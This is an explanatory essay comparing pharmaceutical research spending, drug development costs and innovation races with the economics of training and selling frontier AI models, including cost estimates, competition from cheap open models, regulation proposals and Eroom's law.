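# Pharmaceutical Research Spending and Innovation Races as an Analogy for Frontier AI Investment

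## The comparison between drug companies and AI labs

Drug companies and frontier AI labs both spend a great deal on research before they have anything to sell. A drug company pays for years of laboratory work and trials, mostly on compounds that never reach the market. A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It pays for researchers and computing power to produce a model, then sells access to it, usually after it has begun spending on the next one. Investors, lab executives, safety researchers and government officials have all compared AI labs to drug companies, often to make different points.

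### How a drug reaches the market

Drug development starts with discovery, in which chemists and biologists search for a molecule that acts on some part of a disease and make variants until one looks promising. The company usually files for a patent around this time. The company then tests the compound in animals to see whether it is safe enough to give to people. In the 2024 essay *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, the physician mxschons estimates that this stage takes about 31 months.

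Three phases of human trials follow. In Phase 1 doctors give the drug to a small group, often healthy volunteers, to learn what dose people tolerate. In Phase 2 they give it to patients and look for signs that it works. In Phase 3 they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. According to mxschons's figures, a Phase 1 trial lasts about 1.6 years, a Phase 2 trial 2.9 years and a Phase 3 trial 3.8 years.

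If the results hold up, the company applies to a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Approval covers a specific use in a specific group of patients, and a company that changes the drug or wants to sell it to other patients has to run new studies. About 10% of drug candidates succeed, and the process can take more than a decade and cost around $2 billion, according to *How AI is Rewriting the Economics of Drug Development*, an overview by the investment firm William Blair. In Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025), the pharmacologist David Siderovski describes the bottlenecks as intentional, a way to make sure that a drug is safe and works.

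The patent then makes the company the only seller of the drug. It lasts 20 years from the filing date, so the trials use up part of the term. Economists call the period when the law keeps copies of a product off the market "exclusivity." When it ends, other manufacturers bring out generics, which contain the same active ingredient, and the price falls. The investor Tunguz gives the example of Kirkland's ibuprofen, which is the same molecule as Advil and costs 80% less.

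### How an AI model reaches the market

A frontier lab sells model versions. Each version is a fixed set of trained weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds, with a release date, a name and a price. Before training a version, the lab does smaller training runs as experiments to test data, designs and methods. These experiments are the closest equivalent in AI to drug discovery, and they can cost more than the final training run that produces the version. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs.

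The final run, which may take about three months, trains the model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. A second stage, called reinforcement learning, follows. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the two stages on the podcast Cheeky Pint in August 2025 as learning by imitation and learning by trial and error. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, explain how reinforcement learning works in a subject like mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The model makes many attempts at a problem, each with a long chain of reasoning, and at first most of them fail. When one succeeds, training strengthens the parameters that produced it, which makes similar reasoning slightly more likely.

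The next stage is testing, which *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides into two phases. Developers first examine the base model's abilities and safety. They then test the particular product that contains it, often ending with a pilot, a staged rollout or a silent trial in which the model runs alongside real work. This somewhat resembles the path from Phase 1 to Phase 3 drug trials, but it doesn't end in an approval like the FDA's. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), President Trump's June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary review of new models and gave the government 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

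The lab then sells access. Consumers mostly pay a monthly subscription, while businesses often pay by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word. In early 2026, according to Tunguz's table, Anthropic charged $5 per million tokens sent to its model Claude Opus 4.6 and $25 per million tokens the model generated. Running a trained model is called inference, and each answer uses chips and electricity. Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights. Anyone with the hardware can run these open-weight models, so their developers cannot control what others charge for them.

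### The analogy as five premises

Put as an argument, the comparison has five premises.

1. *One success requires a large sunk cost under uncertainty.* A sunk cost is money that a company cannot recover, whatever happens later. A failed trial leaves nothing to sell. A lab can reuse its chips after a disappointing training run, but it cannot get back the months of computing time.
2. *Further copies are cheap.* The marginal cost, meaning the cost of supplying one more unit, is tiny next to the cost of the first: pennies for a pill, a fraction of a cent for an ordinary chatbot answer.
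3. *A temporary lead lets the seller charge well above marginal cost.* The lead largely determines appropriability, the share of an innovation's value that the innovator can capture. A drug company gets its lead from a patent, a lab from having a better model than its rivals for a while.
4. *Today's losses are therefore investment.* If margins on later sales will repay the research, a loss during the research years is a poor guide to the health of the business.
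5. *Rivalry raises spending while each extra dollar yields less.* Companies spend more than they would alone because a competitor might get there first, and the additional research brings smaller and smaller improvements.

The first four fit into one line of algebra. In the economic model of *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a supplier pays a one-time training cost *F*, serves customers at a constant marginal cost *c* per unit of use, and charges a price *p*. Let *U* be the total use the supplier expects over the model's life, with later use discounted. The supplier trains the model only if

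(*p* − *c*) × *U* ≥ *F*.

Suppose, with invented numbers and no discounting, that a lab charges $10 per million tokens and spends $4 on inference. It recovers a training cost of $1.2 billion once it has sold 200 trillion tokens. If a rival's release forces the price down to $6, the lab needs to sell 600 trillion. A patent protects *p* and *U*. Without one, the lab has to guess how long its lead will last, and that guess determines whether its losses count as investment. The inequality doesn't include a rival, so the premise about rivalry needs a different kind of model.

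Competition can push the price of ordinary software towards zero, but the price of AI only as far as the cost of inference, as thomaaaskirk points out in *Unit economics vs. the singularity*. That cost is small per answer but adds up over billions of answers, and by some estimates in the online book *Price of Thinking*, the industry's total serving bill now rivals its spending on training. For drug companies, making pills is a minor expense by comparison.

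Drug companies and AI labs differ most in how they keep a commercial lead. John Collison, who hosts Cheeky Pint and co-founded the payments company Stripe, pointed out to Amodei that drug companies protect their secrets with patents, and asked how a lab keeps its lead. Amodei answered that simple ideas don't stay secret for long because other people discover them independently. He thought that know-how and the ability to build complicated systems were harder to leak and so easier to defend. Goldstein and Salib are less confident that labs can keep a lead. They think that makers of open models consistently match the frontier of six months earlier at a fraction of the cost.

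The premise about rivalry makes two claims that need separate evidence: that rivalry drives up spending, and that the spending brings diminishing returns. Spending has certainly risen. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. Rivalry need not be the cause, though, since a lab without competitors might also spend more if bigger models earned more. On returns, *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that the payoff from pre-training, the stage in which a model learns by imitation, had begun to fall before cheap open models arrived. That argument leaves out reinforcement learning, which Goldstein and Salib regard as the most important source of progress now.

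### Who draws the comparison

Amodei made the comparison himself in the conversation with Collison, while explaining how a lab can lose more money each year even though every model pays for itself. In his deliberately simple example, a $100 million model earns $200 million the following year, but by then the lab is spending $1 billion on its successor. He likened this to a drug company that develops one drug, then ten if that works, then a hundred, and immediately added that the drug market doesn't have those numbers. He was defending the business model of a company that raises money from investors, which is a reason to read the comparison with caution.

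Investors also use the comparison to make the opposite point. Tunguz calls cheap Chinese models the industry's generics. He finds that leading American models cost an average of $3.38 per million input tokens and Chinese ones $0.48, and he argues that the window for generics, which opens after two decades in pharmaceuticals, opens within weeks in AI. The term "generic" is slightly too strong. A generic contains the same molecule as the original, but DeepSeek V3, which he compares with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, is a different model with similar scores on most benchmarks. A rival drug for the same disease would be a closer match. Buyers do seem to treat the cheap models as good enough for some of their work. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes businesses that can use them for routine coding, summaries and customer service and keep premium models for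 the hardest problems.

Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, apply the economics of patents to AI labs, though they do not say that labs are like drug companies. A patent rewards invention with a limited monopoly. They cite Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt for the idea that innovation is greatest when companies face enough competition to want to improve, but not so much that they cannot profit. They suspect that AI is already near that level of competition. The leaders earn extra profit for being first, and the followers soon take it away, much as generics do when a patent expires.

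Price of Thinking compares AI companies to both drug companies and public utilities. AI companies do risky research, like drug companies, and need heavy infrastructure, like utilities, which invest in a grid for decades.

### Costs, competition and regulation

People who compare AI labs to drug companies may mean that the two have similar cost structures, that they compete in similar ways, or that governments should regulate them similarly. One can accept any of these claims without accepting the others.

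The claim that drug companies and AI labs both have high fixed costs and low marginal costs is the least controversial, but it doesn't settle whether AI will become a monopoly. Railways have the same cost structure, and some antitrust scholars infer from it that AI will end in monopoly. David Cahn of the venture firm Sequoia Capital, quoted in Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, infers that without a monopoly or oligopoly, prices will fall to marginal cost, as they do for airlines. Goldstein and Salib show how the same costs can lead to either result. If one factory can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants and a second company builds another, the two will undercut each other until the price only just covers the cost of making a ball, and neither will recover the cost of building its factory. Drug companies escape this because the law temporarily bars competitors from making the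 same drug, not because of their cost structure.

Whether labs compete like drug companies therefore depends on what, if anything, protects them from competition the way patents protect drug companies. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, think very little does. They looked for precedents in six other industries: railways, electricity, telecoms, cloud computing, chipmaking and aviation. In most of these, the companies that built the capacity captured little of the value it created. They also cite the Bertrand paradox, in which sellers of identical products compete the price down to marginal cost. They expect this to happen with inference because leading models perform alike, cost about the same to develop and are easy to swap. They advise labs to earn money from products and services that customers find hard to leave.

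Amodei disputes the premise that models are alike. On Cheeky Pint he compared them to people with different personalities, and said that cloud providers have built very large businesses selling something much less distinctive. Both sides may be right about different customers. A company that wants text summaries can change suppliers quickly, while one that has built its software around one model's behavior will be slower to switch.

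Drug companies and AI labs are also compared on regulation, which has little to do with research spending or innovation races. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said that future models should reach the public only after they have been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). *Certified Safe* (2024) had already set out a detailed plan for approving frontier models before release, and AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* collects earlier proposals. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, called Hassett's analogy "fundamentally misplaced". In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) also opposes an FDA for AI, but thinks the government's improvised alternative may be worse, since the FDA at least has to decide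 on technical grounds tied to specific risks.

Safety researchers mostly use the comparison to discuss testing. mxschons estimates that 50–90% of drug development spending goes on safety and quality, against low single-digit percentages at AI labs. The drug figure is generous, because it includes candidates that failed for lack of effect and trials that test whether a drug works at all. His statistical point is stronger. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 teams could get dangerous help from a model, testers need about 3,000 independent attempts with no successes. Labs typically rely on teams of three to ten experts. He estimates that a study of this size covering well-funded attackers would cost about $3 billion, at $1 million an attempt, which is roughly a hundred times as much as a Phase 3 trial.

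Regulation could still change how labs compete. The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy* objects that established labs can absorb the cost of approval far more easily than startups can. If that is right, an FDA for AI would slow the followers who now catch up within months, and would give the leading labs some of the protection that drug companies get from patents.

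## What one new drug costs and what one frontier model costs

Estimates of the cost of developing a new drug range from about $700 million to $2.8 billion. Researchers have to calculate these figures because no company gets a single bill for an approved drug. Most of the money goes to compounds that fail, and a large part of the total is a charge for the years investors wait for a return. Published figures for AI models usually take fewer steps to calculate, and many cover only the final training run, leaving out experiments, abandoned runs and staff. A fair comparison has to calculate both costs the same way.

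### How economists calculate the cost of a drug

Joseph DiMasi, an economist at Tufts University, and his colleagues developed the standard method for estimating the cost of a new drug. It starts with the direct cost of one successful drug, then adds the cost of failed drugs and the returns investors forgo while they wait.

A hypothetical company spends $20 million per drug on Phase 1, $60 million on Phase 2 and $200 million on Phase 3. Half of its drugs advance to Phase 2, 30% of those advance to Phase 3, and 60% of those reach the market. On average, it spends the Phase 1 money seven years before launch, the Phase 2 money five years before, and the Phase 3 money two and a half years before. The direct cost of a drug that reaches the market is $280 million.

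9% of the drugs that enter Phase 1 reach the market (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6), so the company has to start about 11 drugs to get one. On average, 5.6 of those enter Phase 2 and 1.7 enter Phase 3. Developing all of them costs $889 million. This is the cost per success, which is total spending, including failures, divided by the number of products that reach the market. Dividing $280 million by 9% would give $3.1 billion, but that would include the cost of a Phase 3 trial for every failed drug, and most of them never had one.

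The last step covers waiting. Investors who put money into a Phase 1 trial could have put it into something else of similar risk and earned a return for seven years. Economists call that forgone return the cost of capital, and adding it gives the capitalised cost. If *c* is the cost of a phase, *q* the chance that a drug entering that phase reaches the market, *t* the years until launch and *r* the yearly cost of capital, then

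capitalised cost = the sum over all phases of (*c* ÷ *q*) × (1 + *r*)^*t*.

At 10.5% a year, the example comes to about $1.42 billion.

| Phase | Cost per drug | Drugs needed for one success | Cost per success | Years to launch | Multiplier at 10.5% | Capitalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20m | 11.1 | $222m | 7 | 2.01 | $447m |
| 2 | $60m | 5.6 | $333m | 5 | 1.65 | $549m |
| 3 | $200m | 1.7 | $333m | 2.5 | 1.28 | $428m |
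| Total | $280m | | $889m | | | $1,424m |

Phase 1 accounts for a fourteenth of the direct cost but nearly a third of the capitalised cost, because it involves the most failures and the longest wait. Success rates also strongly affect the cost per success. With trial costs unchanged, it would fall to $750 million if 40% of drugs passed Phase 2 instead of 30%, and rise to $1.07 billion if only half of the drugs in Phase 3 succeeded.

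The cost of capital matters about as much, and researchers have to choose it. *R&D Costs of New Medicines* (Simoens and Huys, 2021), a review funded by the European drug industry's federation, covers studies that used rates from 7% to 14.4%. Across that range, the capitalised cost in the example would be between $1.22 billion and $1.69 billion. The cost of capital made up between 33% and 51% of the total in four of the reviewed studies, compared with 38% in the example.

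This last step adds a cost that nobody pays in cash. Many large drug companies fund research from sales of older drugs, so no outside investor is waiting for a return. The wait still costs shareholders something, because the company could have paid them that money and they could have invested it. The step makes sense for deciding whether drug research is a good investment, but less sense for working out how much cash a company has to find, where the $889 million is the better number.

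### Four estimates for drugs

In 2016, DiMasi and two colleagues published the best-known estimate of the cost of a new drug. They used confidential cost data from ten large drug companies on 106 drugs developed in-house. Sullivan (2025) reports the average capitalised cost as $2.56 billion in *Rethinking pharmaceutical development*. Simoens and Huys convert this to $2.83 billion in 2019 prices, up from $1.16 billion in the DiMasi team's 2003 study.

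In 2020, Olivier Wouters and colleagues used companies' public financial reports to estimate the cost of developing a new drug. Of the 355 drugs the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018, they found usable data for 63, from 47 mostly small and mid-sized companies. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* (Jackson, Racz and colleagues, 2023) gives their results as a median of $985 million and a mean of $1.34 billion.

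Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimated the cost of a new drug by adding up the costs of each stage of development. They took per-patient trial costs from databases of contracts that drug companies had negotiated for clinical trials. The average Phase 3 trial enrolled 630 patients at about $53,000 each, or some $33 million, and a typical drug needed two or three such trials. The direct cost of all stages was $173 million. Including the cost of failed drugs raised it to $516 million, and adding the cost of capital, at 11%, raised it to $879 million.

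Their breakdown by disease shows that a drug with a lower direct cost can have a much higher capitalised cost. Direct spending is $85 million for a cancer drug and $109 million for an anti-infective. But only 4.1% of cancer drugs make it from animal testing to approval, compared with 15.5% of anti-infectives, so the capitalised cost is $1.21 billion for a cancer drug and $379 million for an anti-infective.

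Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, compared the research budgets that 268 drug developers report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission with the number of patient-months in each company's trials (patients multiplied by months of participation). Each additional patient-month was associated with about $6,500 more in research spending. They used this relationship to estimate the cost of 38 new drugs that the FDA approved in 2019. The median direct cost was $150 million and the mean was $369 million. After they added the cost of failed drugs and an 8.1% cost of capital, the median was $708 million and the mean was $1.31 billion.

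| Estimate | Drugs | Source of the cost data | Capitalised cost per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiMasi and colleagues | 106, from 10 large companies | Confidential company survey | Mean about $2.6 billion |
| Wouters and colleagues | 63, mostly from smaller companies | Public financial reports | Median $985 million, mean $1.34 billion |
| Sertkaya and colleagues | Averages for 13 disease areas | Clinical trial contracts | Mean $879 million |
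| Mulcahy and colleagues | 38 approved in 2019 | Regulatory filings and trial records | Median $708 million, mean $1.31 billion |

### Why the drug estimates differ

Some of the gap comes from comparing a mean with a median. A few very expensive drugs pull the mean up. When Mulcahy and colleagues removed two of their 38 drugs, a cancer drug that its maker had tested for many uses at once and an osteoporosis drug with unusually large trials, the mean fell by about a quarter, to $950 million, while the median fell by less than a tenth. They suggest that the median better describes the typical drug for policy purposes. That is reasonable for estimating what one ordinary drug costs, but whether the industry earns back what it spends depends on the mean, because companies have to pay for the expensive drugs too. Thirty-eight drugs would cost $27 billion in total at the full sample's median and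 about $50 billion at its mean.

Estimates also depend on which companies a study includes. DiMasi's sample contains only large companies and only drugs they invented themselves. A company that buys a promising drug halfway through development skips the early failures, though the seller will want to be paid for them. The sample used by Wouters and colleagues had a larger share of drugs from small companies than the industry as a whole, and a larger share of drugs for rare diseases, which often go through smaller trials. A 2017 study by Vinay Prasad and Sham Mailankody covered only ten cancer drugs, all from small companies. Its estimate was $944 million in 2019 prices, partly because it used the 7% cost of capital.

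Jackson and colleagues suggest that large companies also face higher clinical costs. But in Mulcahy and colleagues' data, the 20 companies with the biggest research budgets spent less per patient-month than the others, about $6,200 compared with $8,500. If large companies do pay more per drug, it is probably because they run more or bigger trials, or because more of their drugs fail.

Researchers also disagree about what to count. Mulcahy and colleagues spread each company's whole research budget, including overhead and marketing studies, over its trials, and they count trials for uses that the FDA never approved. Sertkaya and colleagues count the trials under a drug's own application to the FDA. These differences help explain why the average direct cost is $369 million in the first study and $173 million in the second.

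The main criticism of DiMasi's estimate, made by Mulcahy and colleagues, is that outsiders can't validate the data. The companies supplied the numbers, and they have an interest in high ones because they defend high prices by pointing to the cost of research. The best evidence for DiMasi comes from attempts to redo his 2003 estimate with some inputs from other sources. According to Simoens and Huys, these produced figures between $1.25 billion and $2.12 billion in 2019 prices, all higher than the 2003 estimate. But they replaced only part of the data, and DiMasi co-authored one of them. The consulting firm Deloitte, working from financial statements, put the cost at $1.98 billion per drug in 2019 for the twelve largest companies. That suggests that company size explains a good part of the gap between DiMasi's estimate and the others, and that the secrecy of the data explains less.

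The critics also rely partly on the confidential survey. Sertkaya and colleagues had no contracts covering laboratory and animal work, so they assumed its ratio to clinical spending was the same as in DiMasi's data. That early work is only 7% of their direct cost, but it makes up 40% of their final figure because it has the most failures and the longest wait.

Simoens and Huys also point out that the estimates are all before tax, although companies can deduct research spending, and that they leave out what governments pay for basic research. Counting the tax deduction would lower the estimated cost, but the sales that later repay the research are taxed too, so costs after tax should be compared with revenue after tax. Including public funding would raise the total, because society pays for more than the companies do, but that funding makes no difference to a company deciding whether to start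 a trial.

About $900 million to $2.6 billion is a fair summary of the average cost of a new drug, including the cost of capital. Sertkaya's $516 million, which excludes the cost of capital, is the closest match to how researchers usually calculate the cost of an AI model.

### What a training run costs

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of AI models, much as DiMasi did for drugs. They started with the final training run and had to decide how much of the hardware's price to count toward it. A lab that buys chips still has them after the run, so counting the full price would be like including the whole laboratory in the cost of one drug.

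The amortised cost of a training run is the value its chips lose during the run, plus the electricity. Chips lose value because new ones offer more computing per dollar every year, and by one estimate the loss is about 28% a year. At that rate, $1 billion worth of chips would lose roughly $80 million in value over a 90-day run. By this method, the final training run of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million, and that of Google's Gemini Ultra cost $30 million. The hardware that trained GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy.

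Training OpenAI's model used up the $40 million, but someone had to be able to pay the $800 million before training could start. Drug development has no real counterpart to this difference, because paying a hospital to run a trial leaves a company with nothing it can use in the next one.

Cottier and colleagues then applied the method to 41 models, each among the ten largest of its time. This produced the growth figure mentioned earlier, a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Their data end in December 2023, so they do not cover what labs spend now. Extending the trend from GPT-4, they expected the most expensive run to cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Dario Amodei said in an April 2024 interview that labs would probably come close to that before the end of that year.

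Cottier and colleagues also priced the runs at what a cloud company would charge for the same chips. The result was about twice the amortised cost on average, though it grew at almost the same rate. They consider the rental price an overestimate for most labs, which own their chips or have private deals. Their amortised figure leaves out the interest on money borrowed to buy chips, so it is comparable to a drug's cost before the cost of waiting. Comparing it with DiMasi's $2.6 billion, which includes that cost, would make models look cheaper than they are.

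### From one run to everything a lab spends on research

A final training run is to a model roughly what a successful Phase 3 trial is to a drug. It is the step that produces the product for sale, and quoting its cost alone leaves out the earlier spending.

For four models, Cottier and colleagues tried to add the costs beyond the final training run. They assumed that all the computing behind a model, including experiments and failed attempts, came to between 1.2 and 4 times the final run. For GPT-4, this raised the hardware cost from about $40 million to $90 million. To estimate staff costs, they took the 284 contributors listed in GPT-4's technical report and estimated how much time each had given and what someone in that job earned, including company shares. Across the four models, staff made up between 29% and 49% of the total, and hardware between 47% and 64%. If $90 million is between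 47% and 64% of the total, GPT-4 cost between $140 million and $190 million to develop, or about four times as much as the final run. Data and the buildings that house the chips would add to that.

Newer evidence suggests that the computing multiplier is now much higher. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated from press reports of investor documents that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. The reports listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research whose cost OpenAI had spread over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts the full cost of that research at $2 billion. Only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The largest of these was for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thinks used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the low ends gives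 $130 million and the high ends $1.2 billion, and the true cost probably lies well inside that range.

MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their prospectuses disclosed how much they had spent on computing for research. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models each company had released and compared it with those totals. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of research computing spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Total spending on research computing was therefore between four and ten times the cost of the final runs.

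These ratios are rough, partly because one video model that could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's spending on final runs. The ratios also compare spending rather than the amount of calculation. Labs keep chips busy during a final run, but chips often sit idle during experiments while engineers debug or wait for the next job. Even so, the pattern holds for three companies of very different sizes.

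*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) gives a more detailed view of a smaller project, Moshi, a model that talks and listens, because its developers recorded every run. The final run used between 0.9% and 15.5% of all the computing, depending on the part of the model and the stage of training. The share was highest for the language model, the most conventional part, where the developers presumably needed fewer experiments. Moshi is far smaller than a frontier model, and a lab that trains a much larger one can't repeat the big runs as often. But unfamiliar work probably takes more experiments at frontier labs too.

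It also explains why followers may spend less than leaders, since a lab that knows what worked for others can skip some experiments. Denain and Wu expected followers to put a larger share of their computing into final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to show whether it holds in general.

### Counting successes

Calculating a cost per success also requires counting the successes. For drugs, researchers can count FDA approvals and look up how many drugs entered trials. AI models have no equivalent approval process, so each lab decides what counts as a new model. In the period that Epoch AI matched with OpenAI's 2024 spending, OpenAI released or announced four models that Epoch AI lists as significant: GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, o3 and the video model Sora Turbo. Dividing $5 billion by four gives $1.25 billion per model. Including smaller and preliminary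 versions brings the count to nine, at about $560 million each. Both figures cover only computing, and adding staff costs would raise them.

Failures are also harder to see in AI. Drug companies have to register most trials publicly, which allowed Sertkaya and colleagues to estimate that 8.5% of drugs make it from animal testing to approval. An AI lab can abandon a training run without telling anyone. The $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent outside its final runs included spending on models it never released, experiments that went as planned, and artificial training data. Not all of this spending can be counted as the cost of failure, as it can for a drug that didn't work, because most experiments teach the lab something that it uses in the next model.

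The cost of waiting is much smaller for models. In the drug example, it raises the total by 60%. If a lab spends evenly over the year before a release, the average dollar waits six months, which adds about 5% at 10.5% a year. Even if investors wanted 30% a year, waiting would add only 14%. Delays are expensive for a lab mainly because its chips lose value and its rivals work on their own models while it waits for a run to finish.

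In 2024, developing a leading model already cost about as much as developing a new drug, if all the research computing is included. Counting only the final training run would give a cost several times lower.

### Costs in 2026

More recent figures are larger and less precise. *Sovereign by necessity?*, using Epoch AI's data, estimates that the cost of a final run has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year since 2020, faster than the longer trend. It also estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips, a normal size for frontier work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion to buy.

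*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) assumes that a frontier training run costs about $1.5 billion in 2026 and projects the cost if labs use 2.5 times as much computing each year. If the cost of computing falls by 25% a year, the cost of a run grows by a factor of about 1.9 a year and reaches $18 billion in 2030. If a shortage of memory chips limits the fall to 10% a year, the cost reaches $38 billion. These scenarios depend on labs continuing to make their runs larger, which they don't always do. OpenAI had used roughly 100 times more training computing for each new generation of GPT, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5.

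A lab's total spending is easier to establish, because Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. It spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World, more than Merck, Eli Lilly, Johnson & Johnson or Pfizer. If Sertkaya's figure of $516 million per successful drug is adjusted for inflation, the same amount would bring around fifteen drugs to market.

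Spending on computing has grown even faster than the trend in training costs. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the company's spending for the first half of the year. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion, against $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. These totals mix research with other uses of computing, so they are not training costs and should not be divided by the number of models released. They do show that the labs' spending now exceeds the cost of a single training run, the figure people quote most often.

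### Spreading the risk

A drug company with one candidate in the invented example has a 91% chance of ending up with nothing. It can improve its odds by starting more. If each candidate has probability *p* of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A company with twenty drug candidates, each with a 9% chance of approval, has an 85% chance of at least one approval. It should expect 1.8 approvals and a total bill of $1.6 billion before the cost of capital. That averages $80 million per candidate, compared with $280 million for one that completes every trial, because most candidates drop out before the expensive trials.

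With real success rates, the chance of getting at least one approval depends heavily on the disease. On Sertkaya's figures, twenty anti-infective drugs entering animal testing would have a 97% chance of at least one approval, compared with 57% for twenty cancer drugs.

Few companies can afford this. In 2019 the 20 biggest spenders in Mulcahy and colleagues' data averaged $4.7 billion each on research. The others averaged $140 million, less than the cost of one Phase 3 program in the example. Investors in small companies instead spread the risk by owning shares in many of them.

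The calculation only works if the candidates fail independently. Suppose all twenty act on the same part of a disease, and there is a 50% chance that this is the wrong part and they all fail. If it is the right part, each has an 18% chance of success. Each candidate still has a 9% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success drops from 85% to 49%. Starting more candidates that act on the same part hardly helps, because the chance of at least one success can't rise above 50%.

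A frontier lab's position is closer to this second case. It spreads some risk by trying many techniques in small experiments before committing to a large run. In the development of Moshi, two-thirds of the computing for the last stage of training went on runs that took less than a week on one chip. A lab can drop a technique that fails at that size, much as a drug company drops a compound after Phase 1. It can't so easily spread the risk in the assumptions its models share. The models come from the same staff, often use the same data, and mostly depend on the same belief that more computing will make the next one better. If that belief were wrong, several models would disappoint together. Someone who invested in every frontier lab would have much the same problem, since the labs all make similar bets.

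The loss from a disappointing run is smaller, however. By Epoch AI's central estimate, the final runs of all the models OpenAI released in that period accounted for about a tenth of its research computing, so losing even the largest would have been painful but affordable. A weak model also usually keeps some value, because the lab can sell it at a lower price or train it further. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI reused GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as the base for its o-series reasoning models, with extra training that used at most 30% as much computing as the original models.

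Drug companies also sometimes rescue a failed drug. Pfizer was testing sildenafil for chest pain when it noticed the side effect that led it to develop the drug as Viagra. But it had to run new trials for that use, and a drug that narrowly misses its target in Phase 3 usually earns nothing. The difference is partly legal, since a lab may sell a mediocre model without a regulator agreeing that it works. If governments adopted FDA-style approval for AI, a lab whose model fell short could lose its whole investment, and its risk would be much more like a drug company's.

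## Diminishing returns to research spending

Research productivity is how much a company's research produces per unit of effort or per inflation-adjusted dollar. When it falls, the same result takes more effort or money. People who say that AI labs face diminishing returns may mean that each research dollar produces fewer improvements, that each extra unit of computing adds less to a model's abilities, or that each research dollar brings in less revenue. Any of these can happen without the others. For sixty years, drug companies got fewer and fewer new drugs per research dollar, but for most of that time their research was still an excellent investment.

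### Eroom's law

In 2012 the pharmaceutical investment analyst Jack Scannell and his colleagues calculated that the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this trend Eroom's law, reversing the name in Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Scannell estimates in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that a research dollar in 1950 contributed about 100 times as much to new drugs as one in 2010.

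Most of the fall comes from the growth of spending. If spending grows by a fraction *g* each year and approvals stay flat, productivity halves in

ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years.

*Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder, 2016) cites an estimate that research costs grew 8.6% a year after inflation between 1950 and 2009. If the number of drugs approved each year had stayed flat, approvals per research dollar would have halved every 8.4 years, slightly faster than the observed nine. Growth in approvals of about 0.5% a year, or some 40% over six decades, would explain the difference. This roughly fits the FDA's record of 20 to 30 approvals a year until about 2010, which suggests that approvals per dollar fell because companies spent far more on each drug, not because approvals collapsed.

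Scannell and his colleagues proposed four causes of the diminishing returns. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, he revisits them with Lubroth and says he thinks they still broadly explain the period up to 2010.

Among the causes of diminishing returns, Jack Scannell gives the most weight to competition from old drugs, which he and his colleagues called the "better than the Beatles" problem. Songwriters would struggle if every new song had to beat the Beatles and Beatles records were almost free. Generics often settle at around 10% of the original price and work just as well. They filled about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and fill over 90% today. Companies launched nearly all antibiotics before 1970 and nearly all antidepressants by the early 1990s, so a new one has to compete with good, cheap older drugs. Research money therefore moves to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's,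 where drug companies have had less success.

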